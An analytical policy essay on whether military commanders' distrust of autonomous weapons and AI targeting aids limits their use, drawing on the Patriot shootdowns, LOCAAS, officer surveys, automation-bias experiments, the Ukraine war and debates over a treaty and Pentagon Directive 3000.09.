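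Work, who wrote the CNAS paper, says the historical record "clearly shows" that the US military will scrap a promising weapon if it is too risky, but LOCAAS is the only example he gives. He is also a former deputy defense secretary who wants the Pentagon to remain free to use autonomous weapons, and it helps his case if the military cancelled LOCAAS out of caution rather than because of money. Still, his account is specific about the risk and fits what the weapon was designed to do.

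The other possible examples from his history are weaker. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile could have hit the wrong vessel, because it searched a wide stretch of sea for a ship whose last known position was out of date. It was never used in combat and is no longer in service, but it may just never have had a suitable target, and CNAS gives no reason for its retirement.

The same caution applies to a version of the Army's ATACMS missile that would have carried six submunitions, each able to search for armoured vehicles. The Army never fielded it, and again CNAS does not explain why. The Pentagon is unlikely to have objected to submunitions that choose their own targets, because the United States fielded the CBU-105, a bomb with 40 submunitions that pick out vehicles for themselves, in 1999 and used it in Iraq in 2003.

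Armed forces use Anduril's Altius drone below its full capacity, with an operator reportedly approving each attack. Just Security observes that such policies often stem from remaining technical limits, but it does not name a fault in the Altius or an officer who objected to one. It also interprets the Pentagon's directive to mean that the US military does not currently authorise any fully autonomous offensive weapon. CNAS stresses that the directive does not ban such weapons and only sets up an approval process. Both can be right if no such weapon has yet been through the process. In that case, the restriction comes from the rule rather than from an individual commander's doubt.

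### Sorting the reasons

Armed forces may restrict a weapon for at least five reasons. They may not understand it or be able to predict what it will do. They may understand it well enough to know that it is unreliable. The rules may prohibit its use, a safer version may cost too much, or there may be no suitable target.

| Weapon | Who restricted it, and when | What they restricted | Stated reason | Kind of reason |
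|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Patriot** | US Army, 1984 | Use of automatic mode | Brittle logic, unsuitable against ordinary aircraft | Understood but unreliable |
| **Patriot** | Commanders in the Iraq war, March 2003 | Launchers kept on standby | Apparently a wish for a second look | Partly not understood |
| **Patriot** | US Air Force, after the F/A-18 shootdown | Any shot it had not approved | Two friendly aircraft lost | Unreliable; for the crews, a matter of rules |
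| **LOCAAS** | Pentagon leaders, after the 1991 war | Never fielded | Risk of wrong attacks grew with area and time; a link brought cost and new weaknesses | Not predictable, and costly to fix |
| **Altius** | Users, as reported in 2023 | Attacks without an operator's final approval | None given | Rules or procedure |
| **Anti-ship Tomahawk** | Not established | Never used in combat, later retired | None given | Possibly no suitable target |

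Only the first kind of reason directly supports the claim that commanders refuse weapons because they cannot understand or predict them. An army that leaves a weapon switched off because it knows the weapon will hit friendly aircraft is responding to a known fault, as it would with a rifle that jams, and needs no special doubt about autonomy. By this standard, LOCAAS supports the claim. The launchers on standby support it in part, because commanders imposed that limit within days of the Tornado's loss, long before investigators had worked out what had gone wrong.

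The distinction between unreliable and unpredictable may be too neat. Brittle software fails in situations nobody has thought to list, so an officer who calls it unreliable may mean that he cannot predict when it will fail. On a generous reading, the 1984 guidance would therefore give the claim a third case. This reading would not help with the Tomahawk or the Altius, because no one has recorded a reason for either.

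The column showing who decided gives the claim weaker support. Pentagon leaders stopped LOCAAS, the Army as an institution wrote the 1984 guidance, and the Air Force imposed the strictest limit on Patriot. Only the standby order seems to have come from commanders who were using the weapon at the time, and they left it in automatic mode. Army crews expected missiles to land on them and the troops around them, so they had a strong reason to keep Patriot working. Its mistakes endangered pilots, so it is not surprising that the Air Force insisted on approving every shot.

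Commanders have most reason to hold a weapon back when its errors harm their own side and they can do without it for a while. Their caution may therefore do less to limit autonomous weapons that endanger civilians, who, unlike an air force, cannot take away a drone's authority to fire.

We can't tell from the table's six rows how often officers refuse such weapons. A shootdown leads to an inquiry and a public report, but there may be no record when a captain doesn't use a system because she distrusts it. The published cases could therefore understate refusals by field commanders, though they could also leave out many times when officers had doubts and used the weapons anyway.

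### What forces accepted, and why

Armed forces have accepted a good deal of autonomy in their weapons. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Phalanx, Aegis, Patriot and Harpy-type drones as long-established examples. The practice extends beyond the United States. The *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue* (2021) covers Russia's AK-630M close-in gun and S-500 missile system, Israel's Arrow and an Indian missile defence system.

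These accepted systems most clearly share a narrow kind of target with a signature that sensors can pick out. Phalanx fires at small, fast objects coming towards the ship. Harpy looks for radar emissions, and the CAPTOR mine listened for submarines. Close-in guns also have a crew nearby, and a missile a few seconds away leaves that crew no better option. CAPTOR had the advantage of lying where there was nothing civilian to hit. LOCAAS had a target library too, but it would have looked for vehicles on land, where many harmless things resemble a launcher.

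Armed forces accepted Harpy, although the reasoning that stopped LOCAAS also applies to it. Harpy searches a wide area for hours, and its crew may be unable to call it back. Few civilians operate military radars, but a radar signal does not prove whose radar it is. The American F-16 pilot in Iraq mistook a Patriot's radar for an enemy's and fired at it, and a Harpy over the same area could have made the same mistake. Forces seem to have accepted this risk because radars are dangerous and valuable targets, and perhaps because they could keep Harpies away from areas where their own radars were switched on.

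A system can also lose these advantages when conditions change. Automatic fire suited Patriot when ballistic missiles were the main threat, but not when thousands of friendly sorties crossed the same sky. The Army had accepted the mode for the first set of conditions and kept it in the second. Deveraux (2026), writing for the US Army War College, tries to match autonomy in advance to three jobs: attacking critical targets, protecting forces and denying ground to an enemy. Harpy, Phalanx and CAPTOR are rough existing examples of the three, respectively, though CAPTOR denies sea rather than ground. A list of jobs is a sensible start, but a commander would also have to check who else is in the area, because Patriot was protecting forces both times it shot down a friendly aircraft.

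### Ukraine and the Iran war

Evidence from the war in Ukraine suggests that forces there accept autonomy mainly to counter jamming. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukrainian operators used small drones to strike airfields deep inside Russia. Just Security reports that people still chose the final targets, while software let the drones adjust their course after losing the signal, identify targets by camera and detonate by themselves. Software thus controlled the part of the flight that an enemy could most easily disrupt.

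Russia may have gone further. In February 2025 it deployed the V2U, an attack drone that can reportedly find, select and strike targets without an operator, even where jamming has cut the radio link. The claim that it is autonomous comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which has an interest in how outsiders see Russian weapons, so it warrants some caution. If the claim is accurate, Russian commanders have accepted a weapon that they can't stop after launch, over land and with civilians nearby, where none of the conditions that made CAPTOR safe would apply.

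The Patriot shootdowns may have recurred in the Iran war of 2026. On 1 March, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15s by mistake, killing no one. Four days later, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported that most observers suspected a Patriot battery, but that anonymous sources had told the Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible. If a pilot fired, the incident has little to do with autonomous weapons. If a Patriot battery fired, we first need to know which mode it was in, whether the crew had a working IFF, and what Kuwait's commanders allowed the battery to do the next day.

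## Do officers use systems they do not trust or understand?

Public records leave out many officers' doubts, so researchers have asked officers about them directly. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which teach many of the country's future generals and admirals. Lushenko, an Army lieutenant colonel, found that the officers supported one kind of military AI more than they trusted it.

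### Support without trust

Each officer in the October 2023 survey read one of five scenarios. In four of them, Lushenko varied whether the AI made tactical decisions on the battlefield or strategic ones about the whole war, and whether a person or a machine oversaw it. The fifth, a baseline, specified neither. The officers then rated their trust in the system and their support for it on a scale of one to five.

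The officers were most wary of AI that made strategic decisions under machine oversight. Their trust in it was 18.8% below the baseline and their support 18.3% below. When a person oversaw the strategic AI, trust was 10.5% below the baseline. Officers supported tactical AI under machine oversight, the scenario closest to an autonomous weapon, more than the other three scenarios, and significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests that they may feel obliged to accept a way of fighting that the Army and Navy are basing their plans on. They may also expect it to shorten the time between finding a target and striking it.

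Lushenko compares average scores for trust and support, which can't show how many officers would support a system they distrust. If every officer gave a system three for trust and four for support, support would exceed trust even though nobody distrusted it. He describes the officers as generally distrustful, so some probably did support systems they distrusted. But supporting a technology's adoption commits an officer to much less than launching it over a town.

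Lushenko ran a second survey at the same colleges that month, and nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, according to Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*. Each officer rated nine versions of a new AI technology that the Army uses in a large war against a strong opponent. The versions differed at random in nine features, including precision, autonomy and the number of civilians killed. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports the average trust for each feature on a scale from zero to one. The last column below converts these averages to the original five-point scale, whose midpoint is three.

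| Feature of the technology | Average trust (0 to 1) | On the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Highest precision | 0.70 | 3.8 |
| Person and machine share control | 0.68 | 3.7 |
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 | 3.4 |
| Lowest precision in the survey | 0.59 | 3.4 |
| Most civilian deaths | 0.47 | 2.9 |

Full autonomy lowered trust by about a third of a point compared with shared control, but average trust stayed above the midpoint of the scale except at the heaviest civilian losses in the table. Officers were more critical of fully autonomous systems that carried out strikes, and one wanted any strike system to be more than 95% accurate if no human could be held accountable for it. Another wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but accepted that it was a big part of the future.

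Lushenko presents these results as evidence about AI in strategic decisions. But the scenario was about Army forces using a technology in a war, so the results are at least as much evidence about weapons.

Civilians can also support military AI despite having doubts about it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries and found that those who saw more risk in AI tended to support its military use more. The researchers had expected the opposite, and suggest that some people may see a risky technology as one their own country needs. Fully autonomous lethal force was still the least popular use in every country.

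### A preference for pilots overhead

Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider studied the Americans who direct air strikes for soldiers on the ground, and found stronger distrust of drones where the danger to friendly troops was greatest. In their 2019 paper, as Lushenko summarises it, these controllers' preferences depended on the operation's risk, and they favoured crewed aircraft over drones when troops were under fire. Their 2017 article had reported the same pattern. Drone operators in particular disputed it, according to the Modern War Institute.

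The drones of that period also had human pilots, who flew them remotely and chose when to fire, so a fear of machines that select targets can't explain the controllers' preference. The preference shows that people may distrust an uncrewed aircraft most when a mistake would hurt their own side, which fits the Air Force's insistence on approving every Patriot shot.

The controllers were choosing between two aircraft, though. A controller who preferred a jet might still accept a drone if no jet could reach his platoon in time. The study is therefore good evidence only that people avoid what they distrust when they have something better.

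### From the classroom to the ship

Surveys like these are better at showing what changes trust than at predicting what an officer will do. Because Lushenko assigned the features at random, he can attribute the gap between 0.68 and 0.59 to the degree of autonomy. But he acknowledges that a survey does not reproduce the stresses of a crisis, such as anxiety and lack of sleep. His respondents were also not under enemy fire or pressure from a superior to produce results.

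Officers' answers may reflect the conditions in which they learned to work. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019) opens with a fictional attack on an American destroyer near a Chinese-held reef in the South China Sea. Because the ship is on a peacetime mission, its captain has set the Aegis combat system to require an operator's permission before firing. When the alarm sounds, the crew have less than five seconds to respond, and the missiles hit. Montgomery, a US Navy commander, argues that the armed forces train people in peacetime to put human judgement above the machine's, while survival in war may require them to trust the machine.

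She invented the story to support her argument, but Patriot crews did use automatic mode under Scud attack in 1991. If Lushenko had surveyed those crews a year earlier, many might have said they would never use it.

Ratings of trust are also hard to interpret because Lushenko has defined "trust" in two ways. In 2023 he defined it as a belief that a technology will perform reliably, but in his 2026 article he defined it as a decision to use the technology because of that belief. A low rating could therefore mean that an officer thinks a system is unreliable, or that she thinks it is reliable but would rather not use it. Those two officers might behave differently if someone ordered them to switch it on.

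### Why a little knowledge may be worse than none

Experiments that record people's choices come closer to measuring how they behave. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports one that Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify an aircraft as their own country's or an enemy's from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail.

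In the experiment reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), participants completed five practice rounds and then classified ten aircraft. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and part of the picture was obscured. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst. The researchers described the source as extensively tested or still in testing, and randomly varied whether the recommendation was right. Participants could keep their first answer or change it.

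People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject the AI's advice. People with a little background were the most prone to automation bias, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, where people who know little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

The gun-truck drone shows how this could happen. One officer has never worked with AI and does not want the drone near her troops. A second saw it find every gun truck at a demonstration in the desert and now feels able to judge it. A third helped to test it and saw it attack a van carrying pipes. The first and third officers would both keep the drone out of the town, the first because she knows nothing about it and the third because she knows its flaw. The second would send it because she has seen it succeed but has not seen it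 make mistakes.

This counts against the idea that officers refuse to use what they do not understand. Officers who have never encountered the technology may refuse it, but armies normally give some training to the users of a new weapon, and a half-day course could turn refusal into overreliance. Lushenko's first survey gives some support to the other end of the curve, since officers with more education trusted military AI less.

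Only 25 of the 9,000 members of the public in the 2022 experiment correctly answered the questions testing their knowledge of AI. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 33 of them answered both knowledge questions correctly. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

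| | Young public, 2022 | Cadets, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice on the easier tasks | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Agreement minus disagreement that AI is more accurate than people | +26.6 points | −6.9 points |

The cadets were less than half as likely to make a mistake by following the AI. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source was well tested as when it was still in testing. Whether the source was an AI or a person made little difference. A commander would want operators to respond to evidence of testing this way.

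It's less clear why the cadets did better. Participants from the public scored hardly better than guessing in practice, so they had more reason to take advice, but the difference remained when Kahn and colleagues allowed for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. The cadets also took the test three years later, after chatbots had become common, and had all chosen a military career. Kahn and colleagues think training may explain the result but say they cannot prove it. Background in AI did not predict automation bias in their statistical model. That doesn't rule out the curve, because a model that fits only a steady rise or fall can miss a tendency that rises and then levels off or falls.

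Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of trials, about as often as the public. This figure probably exaggerates the cadets' resistance, because the 516 trials it is based on seem to include those in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. With ten tasks each, 236 cadets would have had about 519 easier trials with AI advice in total (2,360 × 0.5 × 0.44), whether or not the AI agreed. If so, a cadet who was right, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as having rejected its advice. Kahn and colleagues accept that even when the AI disagreed, a cadet may have kept an answer out of confidence in it rather than distrust of the machine.

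The cadets were also not yet officers, and they faced no consequences for a wrong answer. The experiment is better evidence of how future operators might treat a recommendation than of whether a brigade commander would launch a drone.

### Losses, jamming and too many targets

Officers who refuse to use autonomous drones can lose the human operators they rely on instead, as the war in Ukraine shows. According to a 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in one week to attacks by an elite Russian drone unit. Many front-line units have only 50 to 60% of the soldiers they should have. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants to get drone operators off the battlefield, first by letting them fly from anywhere in the country and eventually by making the drones fully autonomous.

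A commander short of operators also has reason to want drones that hit more often. Kirichenko (2025) reports that AI has raised the accuracy of small attack drones from 30–50% to around 80%. At those rates, a unit needs 20 to 33 ordinary drones for ten hits, but only 12 or 13 with AI. With fewer flights, operators spend less time within reach of the enemy. An officer who thought the AI version slightly more likely to hit the wrong vehicle might still choose it to keep her operators alive.

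Jamming adds to the pressure, but it seldom forces a commander to let a machine choose whom to attack. The Cipher Brief describes full autonomy as rare in Ukraine, where most of the software only helps drones navigate, avoid collisions or follow a target during the final approach.

The Ukrainian evidence is also limited because it shows that commanders need these systems, but not that they distrust them. An operator who has watched AI guidance bring drones through jamming for a year may have good reason to trust it. To show that need overrides doubt, researchers would have to ask Ukrainian officers what they thought of a system and then record whether they used it.

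A large number of targets can also push analysts to approve ones they doubt. Ukraine's Avengers software, a decision aid that searches video from drones and cameras, can identify up to 12,000 enemy objects a week, and people validate the targets. At that rate, ten analysts each working 60 hours a week could spend three minutes on each object, and three analysts could spend 54 seconds. An analyst who distrusts the software cannot investigate every object that quickly, so he must either approve most of them without investigating or let the queue grow. The Cipher Brief warns that exhausted analysts and commanders may end up as rubber stamps, although it does not report that this has happened with Avengers.

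Ukraine has gone further with its Octopus interceptor, which is designed to find and destroy incoming drones without human approval for each attack. As with missile defence on ships, the need for speed might reasonably outweigh a commander's doubts.

Staff reductions can leave officers no choice but to use a system they distrust. Kahn and colleagues recount that about 20 people using the targeting software Maven in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a unit in the Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. If the Army came to rely on the smaller team, a commander who distrusted Maven could not simply return to the old method, because she would no longer have enough people for it.

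### Orders from above

The US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 gives commanders reasons both to use AI and to hesitate. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the doctrine says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". It says commanders will need AI to keep their advantage, but must avoid relying too heavily on its output without human oversight. The doctrine also calls for clear ethical guidelines on AI-assisted decisions but does not supply them.

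Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war and the rules of engagement, whatever tool they use. A colonel could cite the passage on responsibility to justify keeping a weapon out of a town, and her general could cite the passage on advantage to ask why she had not used it. Who prevails will depend less on the text than on whose careers suffer after cautious or reckless decisions.

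The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would be a four-star headquarters that promotes the use of autonomous weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November 2026 under which the Pentagon is to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The armed services were to receive instructions on career fields in robotics by 4 December. The command's approved mission includes working with industry to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up its own component of the command.

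A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass it. The plan therefore does not depend on persuading sceptical officers, and depends only partly on persuading Congress.

None of this obliges a brigade commander to launch a particular drone. But once a service has bought thousands of drones and created careers around them, an officer who doesn't use hers will probably have to explain why. The new career fields could also have the opposite effect, because specialists who spend years with these weapons will see them fail and may become more like the third officer in the gun-truck example than the second. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether the services promote people who report faults.

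Fear of rivals may add to the pressure, though Lushenko's surveys differ on whether it is linked to trust. In the first, officers who believed that other countries' adoption of military AI forced the United States to follow tended to trust the technology more. In the second, telling officers that China or Russia had adopted it made no clear difference to their trust. The belief may be correlated with trust without causing it. An officer could also think that the United States must match China's weapons without trusting such weapons any more than before.

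### Systems that only advise

The best-known wartime cases of people accepting AI output without question involve decision aids such as Israel's Lavender, which do not carry out attacks themselves. *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026) cites reporting by the Israeli magazine *+972* that soldiers often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. If analysts mainly checked that the target was male, as other press accounts describe, they would have missed most of those errors, because any man Lavender had wrongly marked would pass the check.

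Citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, Kahn and colleagues think the first reports were probably wrong about people having only seconds to decide. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept.

In the first account, the fault lies with the analysts, who deferred to the software. In the second, it lies with the commanders, who decided how much uncertainty to accept and had the analysts apply that decision. An individual analyst's distrust probably had little effect in either case. An analyst who thought Lavender was wrong too often could reject a name he doubted, but he could not change the threshold for everyone else.

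In another case, the people acting on a mistake may not have known that AI was involved. CNN reported in September 2026 that the US military had prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East during the war with Iran, after an analyst using AI misidentified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the error, and one of CNN's sources believed the incident had "almost started a war".

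As Keating notes, the CNN report does not explain how the analyst used AI or how anyone found the mistake, so he is too confident in calling this an apparent textbook case of automation bias. The analyst may have accepted a false answer without checking it, or made his own error while using the software. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who studied the ground controllers, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their sources, but that AI makes it easier to feel confident and harder to see where the data came from.

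A commander who receives a finished report may see even less. If the report does not mention AI, she has no reason to apply the doubts she might have expressed in one of Lushenko's surveys. The false report in this case travelled a long way up the chain of command, but somebody found the error before the boarding, which shows that a check somewhere in the chain can still work.

In the war's deadliest known example, a strike on the first day hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating attributes the strike to outdated data that was probably fed into Maven, though Maven's exact role remains in question. US forces struck 1,000 targets that day, an average of one every 86 seconds. A commander could have trusted the software to work as designed and still have had no time to check how old its data was.

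These cases may not generalize to autonomous weapons. An analyst using Lavender could act on his doubts about any name by rejecting it, whereas a commander may be able to act on doubts about an autonomous weapon only once, before launch. But the launch is a single, conspicuous decision, and a commander may think harder about it than an analyst does about the last name on a long list.

### Whose distrust changes anything?

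Some evidence suggests that distrust limits use. Ground controllers preferred crewed aircraft when troops were in danger, cadets relied less on an untested source, and war-college officers gave lower ratings to full autonomy. Other evidence suggests that institutions decide what their officers use, and that an individual's trust makes little difference. This interpretation fits the officers who supported tactical AI more than they trusted it, the shortages in Ukraine, and the analysts who worked with Lavender.

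The two readings overlap because institutions also influence trust. In Lushenko's second survey, officers trusted AI more under national or international regulation than under none. A commander who doubts a drone might come to trust it because her service has approved it. Her trust would be better calibrated than before if the approval rested on good tests, but if the service had hurried the tests, she would be relying on other people's confidence.

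Distrust is most likely to limit use when it comes from the political and military leaders who decide which weapons to buy and approve. Pentagon leaders thought LOCAAS was too likely to attack the wrong targets, and no brigade ever received it. Such leaders can also field a weapon despite the doubts of everyone below them, so their trust matters most. We can learn little about their trust from the surveys, whose respondents were future generals and admirals rather than current ones.

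Senior officers just below that level have partial control. Lushenko points out that those he surveyed may have to adopt AI if their superiors direct it, but they have some freedom over how the armed forces develop it, train with it and bring it into units. An officer who distrusts a drone could insist on more tests or delay its use in towns.

Whether a brigade commander or a ship's captain uses a system she does not trust or understand depends on the situation. During planning, she can choose another weapon or restrict this one. Once the enemy has jammed the alternatives or launched missiles at her, her decision depends largely on which weapons her service has given her. Her distrust is then more likely to affect how she uses the system than whether she uses it.

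Individual trust probably matters least for operators and analysts who work through targets that others have set. They can report a fault, reject a bad recommendation if they notice it, or ignore a system while nobody is watching. But an operator who turns down too many targets can be replaced, and the system will stay in use.

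## Can commanders' reluctance take the place of rules?

An operator who doubts a weapon can seldom keep it out of use, but the people who buy and approve weapons can. Some governments think that such caution, together with existing law, makes a treaty on autonomous weapons unnecessary. Australia came close to this argument in Geneva when it said in one statement that uncontrolled systems have no military utility and that a ban was premature.

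Russia relies more on the law. In September 2026, a week after a group of UN experts finished a report on autonomous weapons, Russia's delegate said that international law already applied in full to weapons that use AI and that he saw no convincing case for further restrictions. He said human control was important for obeying the law, but each state should choose its own form of it, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The United States also opposes a new binding agreement because it considers existing law sufficient, the Indian news site ThePrint reported.

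The argument against a treaty is that competent forces do not want weapons they cannot control, the law already forbids attacks that fail to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and national reviews catch unsuitable weapons before troops receive them. On this view, a treaty would only repeat what careful armies already do, and it might ban weapons that work.

The worry about banning good weapons matters most here. If no competent force wants an uncontrollable weapon, competent forces would lose nothing from a ban on such weapons, so they would need another reason to oppose it. A plausible one is that a badly drafted ban could cover too much. The experts' report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that is "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without human intervention. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon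 Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) warns that a literal reading could include a sensor or analysis program just because it might feed data to such a weapon. States might then have to give it the same legal review as a weapon. Sari does not think this breadth is necessarily a flaw, but a government that wants no uncontrollable weapons could still reasonably fear it.

### Whose losses count

Two careful armies can accept very different weapons. In the earlier invented example, a wrongful strike subtracted 300 points. If we call that penalty L and the autonomous drone's rate of wrongful strikes q, the autonomous drone is worth 9 − qL points a mission and the piloted one 7 − 0.001L. The autonomous drone is the better choice when q is below 2/L + 0.001.

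| What the commander counts | L | Highest acceptable q |
|---|---|---|
| All the harm | 300 | 0.77% |
| Only the harm to her own side | 100 | 2.1% |
| Only a fifth of the harm to her own side | 20 | 10.1% |

All three commanders follow their own interests, and none wants a weapon that fails at its job, but the third would still launch a drone that makes a wrongful strike on one mission in ten. Real armies seem to differ too. Pentagon leaders rejected LOCAAS because it might hit the wrong vehicles, while Russia has reportedly sent the V2U to find its own targets over land without a communications link.

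The law obliges every commander to take civilians into account, whatever her preferences, and defenders of self-restraint can point to this obligation. But the law sets no maximum error rate, so two armies can apply the same rule in good faith and still accept weapons with different error rates. A treaty would narrow that difference only if the army that tolerates more errors joined it.

The rise from 0.77% to 2.1% comes entirely from leaving civilians out. A strike that kills bystanders may still destroy its target, so a commander may consider it a success. That judgment could be wrong even on military grounds. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) suggests in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that if an American weapon kills civilians in a country that hosts US forces, that country may stop them using its bases or airspace. An enemy who knows this has a reason to trick the weapon into killing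 civilians there.

Suppose each wrongful strike carries a one-in-ten chance that the force will lose an air base worth 2,000 points. That adds 200 points to L, so even a commander who cares only about her own side should go back to the limit of 0.77%.

This reasoning protects only civilians whose government can withhold something from the United States, such as the use of bases. An enemy government has no American bases to close, so the safety of its civilians depends on the law, the commander's orders and her conscience. The Pentagon does not seem to rely on self-interest to protect civilians, since Bloomberg reports that its revised targeting doctrine includes new material on reducing civilian harm.

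### What a rival's choice does to caution

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump accuses America's competitors of using AI and autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". If he is right, military self-interest has not made those competitors careful. The Pentagon's April doctrine cites rivals' progress as a reason US forces may need full autonomy.

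A careful army can end up in such a race without caring any less about mistakes. Suppose two rival armies each choose between the piloted drone and an autonomous one that makes a wrongful strike on 1.5% of missions. If one army fields autonomous drones, they react so fast that the chance of a hit for the other's piloted drones falls from 0.7 to 0.35. Each army's scores are then as follows.

| | The rival uses piloted drones | The rival uses autonomous drones |
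|---|---|---|
| **The army uses piloted drones** | 6.7 | 3.2 |
| **The army uses autonomous drones** | 4.5 | 4.5 |

As long as both armies use only piloted drones, neither gains by switching. But if each expects the other to switch, both will, and both end up with 4.5 points instead of 6.7. An agreement could prevent this just by giving each army good reason to expect that the other won't switch.

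The usual objection is that a promise doesn't reassure anyone who can't check it. An inspector can't tell by looking at a drone whether it is set to attack by itself. Shortly before the experts adopted their report, Turkey stated for the record that nothing in it should require states to share source code or training data, according to another United Nations transcript. An agreement would also be harder to keep if fielding the drones first brought a large advantage. If an army gained three extra points for being the only one with them, it would score 7.5, and it would do better to field them whatever its rival did.

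We don't know which set of numbers is more accurate, and the answer probably differs between shooting down missiles and hunting vehicles. An enemy will exploit a drone that is easy to fool, so competition can also give an army a reason to look for faults before a war, but only if its leaders think they have time.

### Groups with no review process

The UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminal organisations could increasingly get hold of autonomous weapons that target people unless governments prohibit such weapons, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Most of these groups have no test office or weapons lawyers. Some want to frighten civilians, so they may not mind if a drone attacks the wrong people in a market. They have some reason for caution, because a drone that cannot tell friend from enemy may also attack their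 own fighters. But they can avoid that by launching it far from home.

A group willing to bomb a market will not obey a treaty, so a ban would have to work mainly through suppliers, by giving governments a reason to stop companies from making such weapons and other states from passing them on. Commanders' reluctance cannot do this, because if one army rejects a drone, the manufacturer can sell it to somebody else. A ban would not, however, stop a group from fitting its own software to a commercial drone.

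The text agreed in September may be weak on this point. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version removed references to design and development, the stages where a supplier could most easily build in limits. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty and blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text.

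### How the Pentagon turns doubt into procedure

Neither Russia nor the United States proposes to rely on commanders alone. Both prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The American guidelines are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in 2023 without changing its core (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*).

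Senior officials must approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before troops receive them. The directive's 2023 revision created a working group to help these officials, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). According to Gallego, the directive's procedures are supposed to ensure that a weapon works as intended, stays within a limited area, allows people to end its operation and withstands an enemy's attempts to manipulate it.

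A careful brigade commander would ask about the same things, but in the review, people who can see the test data consider them long before missiles are in the air. In the gun-truck case, a reviewer might have noticed that every test took place in the desert and refused to approve the drone for towns. The commander would then not have had to work this out herself with the enemy close by.

The procedure has gaps, some of them where commanders' caution is also weakest. The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review, though not the legal one, in cases of urgent military need. The 2023 version also exempts some weapons from the senior review, including operator-supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles and attack only equipment. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this exemption made it easier to develop an armed robot dog.

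The central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has no fixed meaning either. US diplomats said in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level changes with the surroundings. That is sensible for a policy that covers both ship defences and drones over towns, but reviewers can disagree about a particular weapon even if they all read the directive correctly. They may soon have harder cases to consider. Just Security says that Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, could eventually produce a fully autonomous weapon.

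Other governments commit to less. Turkey, whose industry makes the Kargu-2, accepted the experts' text on the understanding that its references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard. It said these references should not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also said each state should review new weapons according to its own obligations. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, which makes such reviews compulsory. The United States has not joined either, but its directive requires a legal review. Turkey's statement sets out what it accepts as a duty, but its forces may test their weapons more carefully than that duty requires.

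A defense secretary can rewrite a directive without asking Congress. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in 2026 a Senate committee approved draft legislation on autonomous weapons and military AI, while the House version of the defense bill left more to the Pentagon. The association thought it was uncertain whether the full Congress would pass the Senate's rules.

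### The memorandum of June 2026

NSPM-11, which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and told it to review the new version every year. In late July, Just Security described the update as still pending, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since. The 2023 text therefore remains the best public guide to what the department requires of commanders, testing and displays.

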